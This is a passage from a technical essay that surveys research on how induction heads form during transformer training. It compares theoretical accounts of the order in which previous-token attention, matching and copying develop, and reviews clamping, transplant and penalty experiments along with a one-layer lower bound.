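When p passes 1/2 with ten pairs, 8.4 per cent of the last label's attention goes to its item, up from 5.3 per cent before training. With a hundred pairs the figure is 0.8 per cent, up from 0.5, and the final item's attention to the correct label has barely changed, from 0.500 to 0.504 per cent. The induction head has emerged by the paper's definition, but nobody would notice it in the attention patterns.

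Checkpoint studies usually do look at attention patterns, so it is worth putting the theorem's model on the same scale. The equation for dp/dt can be integrated exactly:

e^p − 1 + (2N − 2)p = (N − 1)m²

This gives the value of m when previous-token attention is at any given level, and therefore how much the final item attends to the correct label.

| Last label's attention to its item | Final item's attention to the correct label, N = 10 | The same, N = 100 |
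|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.9% |

By this measure, the previous-token head comes first in the same model where the theorem puts it last, and both results are correct. The final item's attention depends on m multiplied by the label's attention to its item, so it can't become sharp until previous-token attention is fairly sharp too. The prefix-matching score has the same limitation, because it depends on everything up to and including the match, not just the matching weights.

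The equations also produce a sudden transition. With a hundred pairs, the last label's attention to its item takes about 24,000 units of time to reach 3.5 per cent, and about 1,000 more to reach 50 per cent. Growth in p speeds up the growth of m, and vice versa.

Testing the theorem's order on a real model would need a measure closer to m. The K-composition score is an imperfect candidate. Its early rise in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model fits the theorem's order, but Li's Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to support or contradict it.

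### Derived orders and imposed ones

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, had already used a three-number model on a similar task, in which the label is one of L fixed classes. The numbers represent previous-token attention, matching, and how well the final classifier lines up with the labels. Reddy started all three at zero and trained them together, so the procedure did not impose an order. The classifier improved slowly, and then the two attention numbers rose quickly. The equations share the asymmetry in Muşat and colleagues' model, since the gradient on previous-token attention contains the matching number as a factor.

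One of Reddy's experiments tests whether the slow first stage matters. The initial gradient on the classifier is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.044 with L = 32 classes and N = 8 pairs. It is nonzero because guessing one of the 8 labels in the context beats guessing one of all 32. If every class appears in the context, L equals N and this gradient is zero. When Reddy trained the full network with L = N = 8, two of six seeds learned to use the context and four settled on a worse solution. Learning to copy first therefore seems to help a great deal, though it isn't strictly necessary.

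In the full network with more classes than pairs, both attention measures rose at the transition in all six seeds. Reddy reports no clear lead for either.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used sequences of characters in which most characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare. Each sequence also has a few trigger characters, and each trigger is always followed by the same character within that sequence. The model has separate matrices for previous-token attention, matching and output, while the embeddings and several other matrices stay frozen at random values.

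Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps are enough to build an induction head, first on the output matrix, then on the matching matrix and finally on the previous-token matrix. They chose this order, so the theorem shows that it works but not that a model would follow it when everything trains together. The derivation still explains why the previous-token step comes late. The size of that step is proportional to the strength of the output associations times the strength of the matching associations, so the step does nothing if either is zero.

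They also tested the order by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 updates. The output matrix could learn alone, but the two attention matrices learned nothing until it had learned. Matching was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than previous-token attention was with the matching matrix frozen, and training both together seemed to work better still. This is probably the best evidence that the predicted order isn't just an artifact of the three-number models.

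Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) use the opposite order in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. Each of their sequences comes from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and the model has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the context. They fix the output, set matching to a small positive value, and train the first layer until it attends to the previous symbol. They train matching only after that.

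In this analysis, the gradient pushes each position to attend to the earlier symbol that is most informative about its own. In a two-symbol chain where each symbol matches the previous one 90 per cent of the time, the push towards the symbol one step back is proportional to 0.64, compared with 0.51 for two steps back and 0.41 for three, so attention concentrates on the previous symbol.

The whole push is also proportional to the starting value of matching, so it would be zero if that value were zero. Nichani et al. and Muşat et al. therefore essentially agree about the gradient, but they start matching at different values, and Nichani et al. then freeze it while the first layer learns. Without the freezing, the small starting value probably wouldn't reverse the order, because in the three-number model p grows faster than m only once m reaches about 1.

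Nichani and colleagues also trained all the layers together and found the expected structure in the final weights, but the final weights can't show which part formed first.

Two related papers also build part of the order into their analysis. In *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), the model learns previous-token attention in the first training stage, and the proof closely follows that of Nichani and colleagues. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) assumes that the output matrix has already been learned and works out how the first layer then learns.

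| Account | Order | Where the order comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Copying, matching, previous-token attention | Derived, with all three training together from zero |
| Reddy, three-number model | Copying slowly, then the other two quickly | Simulated, with all three training together from zero |
| Bietti and colleagues, theorem | Copying, matching, previous-token attention | Imposed, one gradient step each |
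| Bietti and colleagues, freezing experiments | Copying first; matching is easier to learn before previous-token attention than after it | Observed |
| Nichani and colleagues | Previous-token attention, then matching, with copying fixed | Imposed, one stage each |

Some evidence from outside induction also suggests that copying is learned early. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a model with one attention layer to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. When they trained both parts together, the output weights picked out the right symbol before attention did. They also proved that a single attention update followed by any amount of output training fails for at least one target symbol. Updating the output once, then attention once, then training the output to the end succeeds. Because their model has only one attention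 layer, it can't show whether matching or previous-token attention forms first.

### Which assumptions fail in language models?

The assumption that weights start at exactly zero delays the growth of p most directly. Language models start from random weights, so some heads will weakly match a few tokens by chance, and previous-token attention can get a small gradient from the first update. Muşat and colleagues treat zero as an approximation to small random weights, which seems reasonable for an average head but less so for whichever of several hundred heads happens to start with the strongest match.

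A follow-up paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), extends the few-number reduction to a much wider class of tasks. It proves that training stays within this reduced set of weights if it starts there, but shows only by experiment that training from other starting points moves towards it. When several circuits could solve the same task, the starting weights determined which one formed, so different random starts might also change the order in which the parts form.

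Training only three numbers is probably a milder simplification, since the runs that trained 19 numbers looked much the same. But even in those runs, each layer's output has its own slot. In an ordinary transformer, the later head also has to learn which subspace to read from, a step the theorem does not include.

The theorem also ties the final item to the last pair, while in ordinary text the earlier occurrence can be anywhere. It's hard to tell what effect this difference has. In the N = 3 table, the first label holds its item at full strength from the start, which should help matching, but several wrong positions also hold some of that item.

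The gap between N and N² depends on plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can then move about as fast as one with a large gradient. With Adam, the parts might still form in the same order, but much of the gap in timing would probably disappear.

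The predicted order may depend most on an assumption that isn't listed in the theorem, which is that the loss counts only the final label. Under that loss, previous-token attention can help only through the induction circuit. A language model, however, has to predict every token, and knowing the last two tokens usually gives a better prediction than knowing only the last one, so previous-token attention can lower its loss even without the induction circuit.

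### Does the previous-token head form early because it is useful alone?

Previous-token attention would need to be only slightly useful for something besides induction to reverse the theorem's order. Suppose this other use lowered the loss and so pushed p upwards at a constant rate u. If we add u to the equation for p, then p stays ahead of m once u reaches about 1/(2N²), the rate at which m starts to grow. This threshold falls as the context gets longer, and with a hundred pairs it is only half a per cent of the gradient that first moves c.

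Common sequences of three or more tokens are an obvious source of such a push in natural text. Hoogland and colleagues' model was learning these sequences when its previous-token attention began to rise.

Previous-token attention develops differently in tasks without this separate use. In Reddy's network, it showed no clear pattern until the transition. In the freezing experiments by Bietti and colleagues, where the loss counted only the characters that follow repeated triggers, the previous-token matrix learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. They think this is because triggers usually first appear early in a sequence, where an induction head has to find them. So in that task, previous-token attention developed fastest at the positions useful for induction.

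In Bietti and colleagues' data, the next ordinary character depends only on the current one, so the character before that doesn't help predict it. Their remark that the previous-token head is useful at all positions, whatever the distribution of the characters that follow triggers, is therefore not evidence that the head has a separate use.

That makes the explanation plausible, but it is still an inference. Natural text differs from these tasks in many other ways, and none of these studies varied only how useful previous-token attention is on its own. A rival explanation is that checkpoint studies measure attention, so they could find the previous-token head first even if it had no use on its own, as happens in the three-number model.

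The two explanations predict different timing. If previous-token attention has no use apart from induction, it should stay close to its untrained level for most of the run-up and then rise sharply just before induction. If it has another use, it could rise much earlier and more gradually. Hoogland and colleagues' model fits the second pattern better, because previous-token attention was already rising thousands of updates before prefix matching. The Pythia results fit either explanation. The previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512, with most of the rise in induction still to come, and the three-number model would give about the same score without a separate use.

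A fairly small experiment could separate them by training the same model on each of two artificial languages with identical repeated patterns. Outside those patterns, the next token would depend only on the current token in the first language, and on the last two tokens in the second. If the previous-token head forms early because it is useful on its own, its attention to the previous token should rise long before induction in the second language, but only just before it in the first.

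## What happens when one part of the circuit is supplied in advance?

We can test which part of the circuit delays the others by giving the model one finished part at the start and seeing how it learns the rest. This is more direct than observing the order in which the parts appear, since that order doesn't show which part causes the delay. If a previous-token head were the only thing missing, a model that had one from the start should learn induction almost at once.

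In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues found that supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern made very little difference. Supplying the whole first-layer computation helped much more, but the model still stalled before it learned induction, because matching and copying had yet to develop.

### A task five tokens long

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. If the sequence is A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. This is a two-way one-shot task, with two classes and one example of each. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to find the answer in the context. Most runs use 50 characters and five labels, and a separate image network converts the drawings to vectors before they reach the transformer.

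The transformer has two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its loss counts only the final answer. In a normal run, accuracy first settles at about 50 per cent. By then the model restricts its answer to the two labels in the context but gives them equal probability, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Later the loss drops suddenly, several second-layer heads start attending to the correct label, and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent. The trained model also handles characters it has never seen and pairs of labels that never occurred together in training.

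In each clamp, Singh and colleagues fix one part's activations at the values a perfect version would produce and train the rest of the network as usual.

Perfecting a part only in saved checkpoints differs from supplying it throughout training, because the rest of the network still developed without it. Singh and colleagues found that the model learned copying smoothly when they clamped a perfect match throughout training. But when they gave the perfect match to checkpoints of a normal run, the loss still fell suddenly across checkpoints, as if copying were hard to learn. Checkpoint studies can therefore make an easy part look hard if that part gets little gradient until the others are in place.

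They also found that copying trained weights into a new model is a poor substitute for clamping activations. They fixed the first layer to the weights of a trained model and trained only the second. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialisation than when they came from different ones, even though the supplied first layer already performed its function in every case. This is probably because each trained first layer writes into different subspaces.

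### Why parts that multiply learn late and suddenly

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a small model of three vectors, a, b and c, which stand for three parts of a circuit. Their product has to match the product of three target vectors, u, v and w:

loss = ½ · Σ (u_i·v_j·w_k − a_i·b_j·c_k)², summed over all i, j and k

As in the earlier toy calculation, the gradient on each part contains the others as factors, so none of the three vectors changes if all are zero. This is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, but the surface around it is nearly flat. Suppose each unfinished vector moves a small fraction ε of the way to its target. The loss then falls roughly in proportion to ε if one vector is left to learn, ε² if two are, and ε³ if all three are. When ε is 0.01, ε² is a ten-thousandth and ε³ is a millionth.

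If b and c are already at their final values, the gradient on a depends only on the error left in a. That error shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time, so the curve is a smooth exponential that is steepest at the start.

The same thing happens when each part is a single number. In the example below, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², every part still to be learned starts at 0.1, and supplied parts stay at 1.

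| Parts still to learn | Output at the start | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three | 0.001 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

With three parts to learn, the output spends about 80 per cent of the time below 0.1. Supplying any one part cuts the time spent below 0.1 from 8.0 to 1.2, so a shorter wait doesn't show that the supplied part was special. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every row. This simple version explains why there is a plateau, but not why supplying a part also shortened the drop in the real network.

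### What each clamp changed

In these experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active, the one that becomes strongest in the full model. The step numbers in the table refer to the five computations listed earlier: attending to the previous token, copying it forward, reading from the right subspaces, matching, and copying to the output.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
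|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer computation (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The complete match (steps 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key side of 3) | Copying to the output | Smooth, with no plateau |
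| Copying to the output (step 5 and the value side of 3) | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying to the output | Matching | Close to smooth |

These "iterations" seem to be training sequences, not updates. Each update uses 32 sequences, so 200,000 iterations would be about 6,250 updates and 75,000 would be about 2,350.

Three subcircuits follow from the curves. Copying is smooth to learn alone, so it behaves like a single part. With copying supplied, the plateau remains, so what is left must contain at least two parts that depend on each other. Supplying the first layer as well makes the curve nearly smooth, which leaves matching as one part and the first layer as the other. The result is:

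- First layer: attend to the previous token and copy it forward.
- Match: build the query and key from the right subspaces and compare them.
- Copy: read the value from the right subspace and pass it to the output.

These correspond closely to the three numbers p, m and c in the theory of Muşat and colleagues, although Singh and colleagues found them by intervening in a network with ordinary random starting weights. The division also helps explain the effects of the data, since more characters slow the match and more labels slow the copy.

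The evidence that the first layer is a single part is less direct, because none of these clamps left only the first layer to learn. That layer could contain two parts that also depend on each other. The main results held across five initialisations.

Singh and colleagues also showed that copying can start before the match is perfect, by fixing one head's attention at various mixtures of the correct and incorrect label. With 70 per cent on the correct label and 30 per cent on the incorrect one, the network learned to copy more slowly than with a perfect match. As the mixture approached 50–50, the usual plateau and drop returned. When the head attended only to the wrong label, learning became smooth again, because the network copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one.

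### Is the previous-token head the missing part?

In this task, a model given perfect previous-token attention still has four other steps to learn. Supplying the complete first layer removes one more, but the remaining three still slow each other's learning. Supplying copying, the supposedly easy step, shortened the drop in loss at least as much as supplying the first layer did.

This result shows what slows learning, not which parts are necessary for it. In the three-vector model, removing any part would stop learning completely, but learning is still delayed when any one part is supplied in advance.

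The result for previous-token attention may not carry over to language models, because the sequences in this task are so short. An untrained head already gives the preceding character half its attention at the first label, the second token, and a quarter at the second label. Clamping that attention to one therefore increases it only twofold and fourfold. A thousand tokens into a document, an untrained head gives the previous token about 0.1 per cent of its attention, so perfect attention would be a thousandfold increase. Attending to the previous token may therefore be a much larger part of what a model has to learn from natural text. It may also help with predictions in natural text that don't involve induction, which it can't do in this task because only the last prediction counts.

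Some of the clamps also supply more than the parts they are named for. To supply the first layer, Singh and colleagues run the second layer twice. If the original sequence is A 0 B 1 A, the first pass uses A A 0 B A, in which each label and the second character are replaced by the token before them, and stores the attention patterns. The second pass applies those patterns to the original sequence. The model therefore never has to separate a token from its label in the same residual stream, as it would with a real previous-token head. The clamp on copying turns attention scores directly into scores for the two labels and rules out the other three. These shortcuts make it hard to rank the parts by how much time each clamp saves.

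Clamping several first-layer heads to previous-token attention shifted the drop only slightly, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying and can't do so when forced to attend to the previous token.

### Several heads for each job

The wiring of the trained model supports this suspicion. Heads 1, 2 and 5 in the first layer attend to the previous token, and the other five mostly supply information that the second layer copies. When Singh and colleagues removed heads 1, 2 and 5 but kept the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. When they removed the other five in the same way, it fell to 34 per cent, so copying depends on the first layer, as matching does.

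In the many-to-many wiring mentioned earlier, first-layer head 2 can support second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3. First-layer head 5 can support second-layer heads 1 and 3, and first-layer head 1 can support second-layer head 3. These routes were found by leaving one head active in each layer while holding the second layer's values at their normal settings. The best route, from first-layer head 2 to second-layer head 3, reached 90 per cent accuracy.

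Removing heads one at a time had hidden most of this, since only removing head 2 had a strong effect. Heads 1 and 5 looked unimportant because other heads could perform the same function.

The second layer has similar redundancy. After training, head 3 alone could solve about 98 per cent of the sequences, and so could the other seven heads together. Singh and colleagues then trained the model eight times from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active in each run and a different head each time. Every head learned the task nearly perfectly, but later than all eight did together.

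Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, and it also formed first and became strongest in the full model. This fits the idea of a race in which the head with the most favourable starting weights wins. The other heads fit less well. Head 1, for example, came second in the full model but was the third slowest alone. Training head 3 with one other head brought the loss curve close to that of the full model, though the order still didn't match. Across five initialisations, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger, but the relationship was fairly loose.

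### Supplying the later half

The first set of experiments did not include a clamp that supplies matching and copying and leaves the first layer to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later came close to this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a similar two-layer model with 12,800 character classes. When they changed the labels in every sequence, the model stalled for a long time. When they fixed the second layer and output weights to those of a model that had finished training on a related task, the first layer learned quickly.

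The donor model had trained on characters with permanent labels, and each sequence also showed the correct pairing. It first learned to use the pairing in the context, and later switched to remembering each character's label but choosing only among the labels in the context. During this switch, the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to the current one. The second layer hardly changed, and it still worked for induction when a new first layer trained in front of it.

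The donor's earlier use of induction might have affected those weights, so the researchers also took second layers from a model whose training data never made induction useful. Weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences let a new first layer learn the in-context task, but earlier and later weights didn't. So the later half of the circuit can develop for another purpose and then be reused, at least for a limited period. Reddy's slow classifier stage was also useful for more than induction, but here the reusable part includes the matching mechanism as well as the output.

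Supplying a finished attention pattern removes the plateau in other tasks too. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Fixing the embeddings and attention weights at their final values let the remaining layers learn without a plateau, whereas supplying the final MLP, or the final embeddings and output layer, did not help. This agrees with the induction results, in that the rest is usually easy to learn once attention is on exactly the right positions. It is weaker evidence about the previous-token head, because the model has no second attention layer that depends on the first.

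In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could continue a repeated string and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing ability. These heads included some that attended to the previous token and some that attended to the token to copy.

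This suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already copy the answer once its heads attended to the right places, which fits the theoretical result that copying comes before good attention. But Baherwani and colleagues patched saved models without training them further, so they didn't measure how fast the missing attention would have developed. They also took the patterns from the test prompt, so the patterns supplied the location of the answer as well as a general skill. The previous-token patterns are hard to interpret here because replacing an induction head's whole attention pattern includes the previous-token head's contribution to it. Any further benefit has to come through other heads or the values.

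### Transplanting a circuit between language models

Fittschen and colleagues supplied parts of the circuit to a 127-million-parameter model before training it on English. They trained a donor model on other data, then discarded its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer and kept everything in between, so the new model could inherit a way of processing tokens but not the donor's table of token meanings. They also reset the optimiser.

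They followed the timing of induction for three donors, each trained on 100 million words or the equivalent:

| Donor data | Induction heads in the donor? | Effect on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| English text | Yes | Induction heads form earlier |
| Grammatical tags in place of English words | Yes | Induction heads form earlier |
| Shuffle-Dyck, sequences of matching brackets whose pairs may cross | No | Induction heads form no earlier than from random weights |

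A model without a donor formed induction heads after roughly 15 to 30 million words. At best, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was about 30 per cent lower with the English donor than without a donor, and 17 per cent lower with the tag donor. Both gaps were largest while only the models with donors had induction heads, and they narrowed as the model without a donor formed its own. The models with donors mostly used the same heads for induction as their donors had, so they seem to have kept the circuit instead of building another one.

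The bracket donor is the most informative about the order in which the parts form. All three later runs inherited one previous-token head from it, but induction did not appear any earlier. This agrees with the clamping result, where one available previous-token head was also not enough to start the transition early. The evidence is weak, though, because the inherited head may not have written the new tokens' identities in a form that later heads could use. The bracket donor did lower perplexity by up to about 15 per cent, but this advantage peaked before any of the models had induction heads, so it must have come from something else.

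Fittschen and colleagues tested which parts of the English donor mattered by grafting selected parts into an otherwise random model and, separately, by re-randomising the same parts in a complete donor. The table gives the share of the donor's full perplexity gain that remained after 30 million words of training. The bottom layer includes the MLP that produces the constant used by the previous-token heads.

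| Parts | Gain when grafted into a random model | Gain left when re-randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads | 31% | 87% |
| Four induction heads | 19% | 71% |
| Both kinds of head, without the bottom layer | 15% | 59% |
| Bottom layer and previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Bottom layer and induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| Bottom layer and both kinds of head | 79% | 6% |
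| Bottom layer and six randomly chosen heads | 37% | 28% |

The bottom layer alone gives 14 per cent and the six circuit heads alone give 15, but together they give 79, much more than the sum. Parts whose effects multiply would produce this pattern, though the table doesn't show that the three-vector model is right.

Previous-token heads seem to help more here than in the labelling task. Adding two of them to the bottom layer raises the gain from 14 to 64 per cent, while adding four induction heads raises it only to 39, about the same as six random heads. The longer context could explain part of the difference, and so could the graft, which supplies the heads' copying weights along with their attention. But the 64 per cent does not measure how much sooner induction appeared, because perplexity measures general prediction, and previous-token heads can help predict common word sequences even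 before induction forms.

By contrast, the re-randomised donors still kept 87 per cent of their gain without their two previous-token heads. Other heads in the donor may have performed the same function, or the model may have relearned it quickly because the components that used those heads' output were already in place. Either way, these two heads were not a bottleneck once the rest of the donor was available.

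The circuit that Fittschen and colleagues wrote by hand is the cleanest test of whether the benefit comes from the computation itself. They copied no weights from the donor, but they did use measurements of it to decide where to put the parts and how strong to make them. After 30 million words, the model with the handwritten circuit reached a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for random weights. Inherited knowledge of English is therefore not needed to explain the head start.

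This experiment covers one architecture, one small model size and one training budget, and it measures only perplexity. Donors trained on only a million words of natural language were worse than no donor, raising perplexity by 24 to 51 per cent after 10 million and 30 million words of later training. Even the good donors mostly made the model improve sooner. The best English donor lowered perplexity by 45 per cent after 10 million words, but by only about 1 per cent after 300 million, by which time the baseline had long had induction heads.

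## Can an induction head form without a previous-token head?

An induction head can form without a separate attention head for finding the previous token. Olsson and colleagues trained models whose keys received the previous token by another route, and they also saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently. It is much less clear whether induction can form when a model cannot tell which token directly follows another.

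### What a single layer can't do cheaply

As explained earlier, a head in the first layer can't see which token precedes the one it attends to. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem about size. Their task is to output, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision solves this for every sequence of n tokens. Then, for some constant c,

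h·m·p ≥ c·n

This holds even if the vocabulary has only three symbols. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only needs to grow as log n (if the vocabulary has at most n symbols).

The proof uses a game in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has a number i from 1 to k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message has to contain at least k bits of information.

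The game can be written as an induction problem. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with 0, except that he puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

The correct continuation is 0, because 0 followed the earlier question mark.

In a one-layer model, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token. Alice can therefore work out what her positions contribute to the final position without knowing where Bob put his question mark. For each head, she needs to send only m + 1 numbers, which are the m entries of a weighted average of her values and their total weight. Bob adds the contribution of his own positions and computes the model's answer. The message takes h·m·p bits, up to a constant factor,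 so h·m·p can't be much smaller than k, which is about n/2.

The head combines the candidate answers before anything has identified the right one, so the result has to preserve them all. A large enough model could do this by giving every position its own coordinate, attending evenly to the whole context, and leaving the search to the output layer, which the theorem allows to be any function. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, notes that one-layer models face a similar limit when they have to recognise properly nested brackets, so the limit isn't specific to induction.

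The theorem alone doesn't explain why one-layer models fail in practice. Olsson and colleagues trained such models with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, h·m·p is about 147,000, so the bound doesn't rule out a solution in these models. They still never formed induction heads, probably because training doesn't find such an unwieldy solution.

The theorem also does not imply that the first of two layers must contain a previous-token head. Something has to connect neighbouring positions before the final lookup, but the theorem does not establish what.

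### Putting the previous token into the keys

The simplest alternative is to build the connection into the architecture. In the "smeared key" models of Olsson and colleagues, each head replaces its key at position j with a mixture:

k(j) ← σ(α)·k(j) + (1 − σ(α))·k(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The first token's key does not change.

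With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The paper describes the same shift for larger models, but the smeared-key models it lists have only one or two layers, and each was trained once.

The algebra of the circuit shows why this works. Write s for σ(α). In a one-layer model, the raw score from position i to position j becomes

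s·e(i)ᵀ·M·e(j) + (1 − s)·e(i)ᵀ·M·e(j−1)

An ordinary model can get the right-hand term only through K-composition. Both terms use the same matrix M, so a head that matches identical tokens attends to the earlier A as well as to the B after it. At s = 0.5 the two positions score equally. If s is 0.2 and a full match is worth 10, B scores 8 and A scores 2, and B gets about 400 times as much attention as A. The model still has to learn to lower s, but that means learning one number per head instead of an extra head.

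Smeared keys don't contradict the theorem, because its proof relies on Alice being able to compute her contribution alone. With smeared keys she can't, since the key at each of her positions includes the symbol Bob wrote just before it.

So the experiment removes the need for a separate previous-token head but still provides that head's function. The earlier transition in two-layer models also fits the clamping results, in which supplying what the first layer normally computes made induction form sooner.

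The smear is a convolution of width two over the keys. Other architectures that mix neighbouring positions before attention, through a short convolution or a recurrent layer, can give the keys the same information. Such a model might form induction heads without a previous-token head appearing at any checkpoint. That would be weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because they have to learn to fetch the previous token.

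### Penalising the usual ways of building the head

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li tried to make previous-token attention harder to learn in otherwise ordinary transformers. The models had two layers with four heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token came after which, and the next token matched the rule 90 per cent of the time. Li trained five seeds of each set-up. Some models used learned absolute positions (a vector for each position, added to the residual stream), and others used rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys instead.

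One penalty pushed M = W_Qᵀ·W_K towards symmetry. If M is symmetric and the positions are absolute, the score from position 7 to position 6 must equal the score from 6 to 7, which rules out the direct way of looking one step back. The other penalty, used only on rotary models, removed the sine terms from their scores. Those terms differ between one step back and one step ahead, while the remaining cosine terms are the same for both.

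| Positions | What the penalty removes | Steps until induction forms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing | 600 | |
| Absolute | Asymmetry in M | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | Nothing | 940 | |
| Rotary | Sine terms | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |
| Rotary | Asymmetry in M | about 1,560 | 1.66 times |

Every set-up reached the same final performance, with strong previous-token heads and strong induction heads. The delays are clear despite the small number of runs. All five runs with either symmetry penalty were slower than all five unpenalised runs, and the runs with the sine penalty barely overlapped with the unpenalised ones.

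The models still learned to attend to the previous token despite the penalties. With absolute positions, a symmetric head can score both neighbours equally and still attend only to the previous one, because the causal mask (the rule that no position can attend to a later one) hides the next token. Rotary models without sine terms did something similar, and their attention still peaked one step back.

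The rotary models with a symmetric M kept their sine terms, and their preference for each distance looked the same as in unpenalised models. So they found the previous token in the usual way but still took 1.66 times as long. The penalty must have slowed something else, or slowed learning in general. Li didn't include a harmless penalty of similar strength for comparison, so we can't tell how much of any delay comes from having to find another way to attend one step back.

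A companion note by Li also suggests that the 2.9-fold delay overstates how hard the symmetric solution is to learn. Encouraging that solution, instead of penalising the usual one, produced only a 1.3-fold delay.

Li had registered predictions before the runs and was most surprised by how much symmetry hurt models with absolute positions, since large trained models of this kind, such as GPT-2, end up with nearly symmetric previous-token heads. These large models train on at least a thousand times more data, so a head's form at the end of training may differ from its form when it first appeared.

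These penalties blocked only particular ways of implementing previous-token attention. Every model still ended up with a previous-token head, so the experiment shows that none of the blocked mechanisms is necessary for forming one. It can't show whether an induction head can form without a previous-token head.

### Finding the earlier copy first

A model can also do induction without a head that attends to the previous token. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of this method in GPT-2 and called it pointer arithmetic. The two routes compare as follows in the earlier example, "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs".

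| | Usual route | Position route |
|---|---|---|
| The first head attends | from "Dursley" to the "Mrs" before it | from the second "Mrs" to the first |
| It copies | the token "Mrs" | the position, 1 |
| The second head looks for | a token preceded by "Mrs" | position 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The first head's output changes | the second head's keys | the second head's queries |

The first head in the position route is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier occurrences of the current token and copies their position. The second head shifts that position forward by one, attends there and copies "Dursley". Researchers call this Q-composition because the second head builds its queries from the first head's output.

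The prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish the two routes, since in both the second head attends to the token after the earlier copy. If a model used only the position route, a checkpoint study could find high induction scores without a previous-token head. The part to look for earlier in training would then be the duplicate-token head.

The position route requires position information that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so its heads can copy them. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained for their main experiments don't add position vectors to the residual stream, and neither do models with rotary encoding, such as Pythia. A rotary model could perhaps reconstruct positions in its residual stream and use those, but it would have to learn this additional step.

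GPT-2 doesn't seem to rely on the position route alone. For each of three induction heads in GPT-2, Li ranked all earlier heads by how strongly they K-compose with it. The same previous-token head ranked first all three times, out of 60 or 72 candidates. So the usual route is present too, but neither result shows how much of GPT-2's induction each route accounts for.

### Duplicate-token heads in OLMoE

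Some evidence suggests that duplicate-token heads also matter in OLMoE, a rotary model. Xu removed some heads that had belonged to the induction circuit early in training but had since stopped behaving like induction heads. The effect of removing them depended heavily on what they had become.

| Head in OLMoE | What happened to it | Change in induction accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 1 | Induction head that became a duplicate-token head | −3.1 percentage points |
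| Layer 10, head 2 | Induction head that became an attention sink | −0.3 |
| Layer 3, head 15 | Duplicate-token head throughout | −3.2 |

Removing random heads from the same layer as the last one caused a drop of only about 0.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, the three heads that lost their induction pattern all became attention sinks. Removing them caused a 10.2-point drop when the circuit first formed but made no meaningful difference by the end of training.

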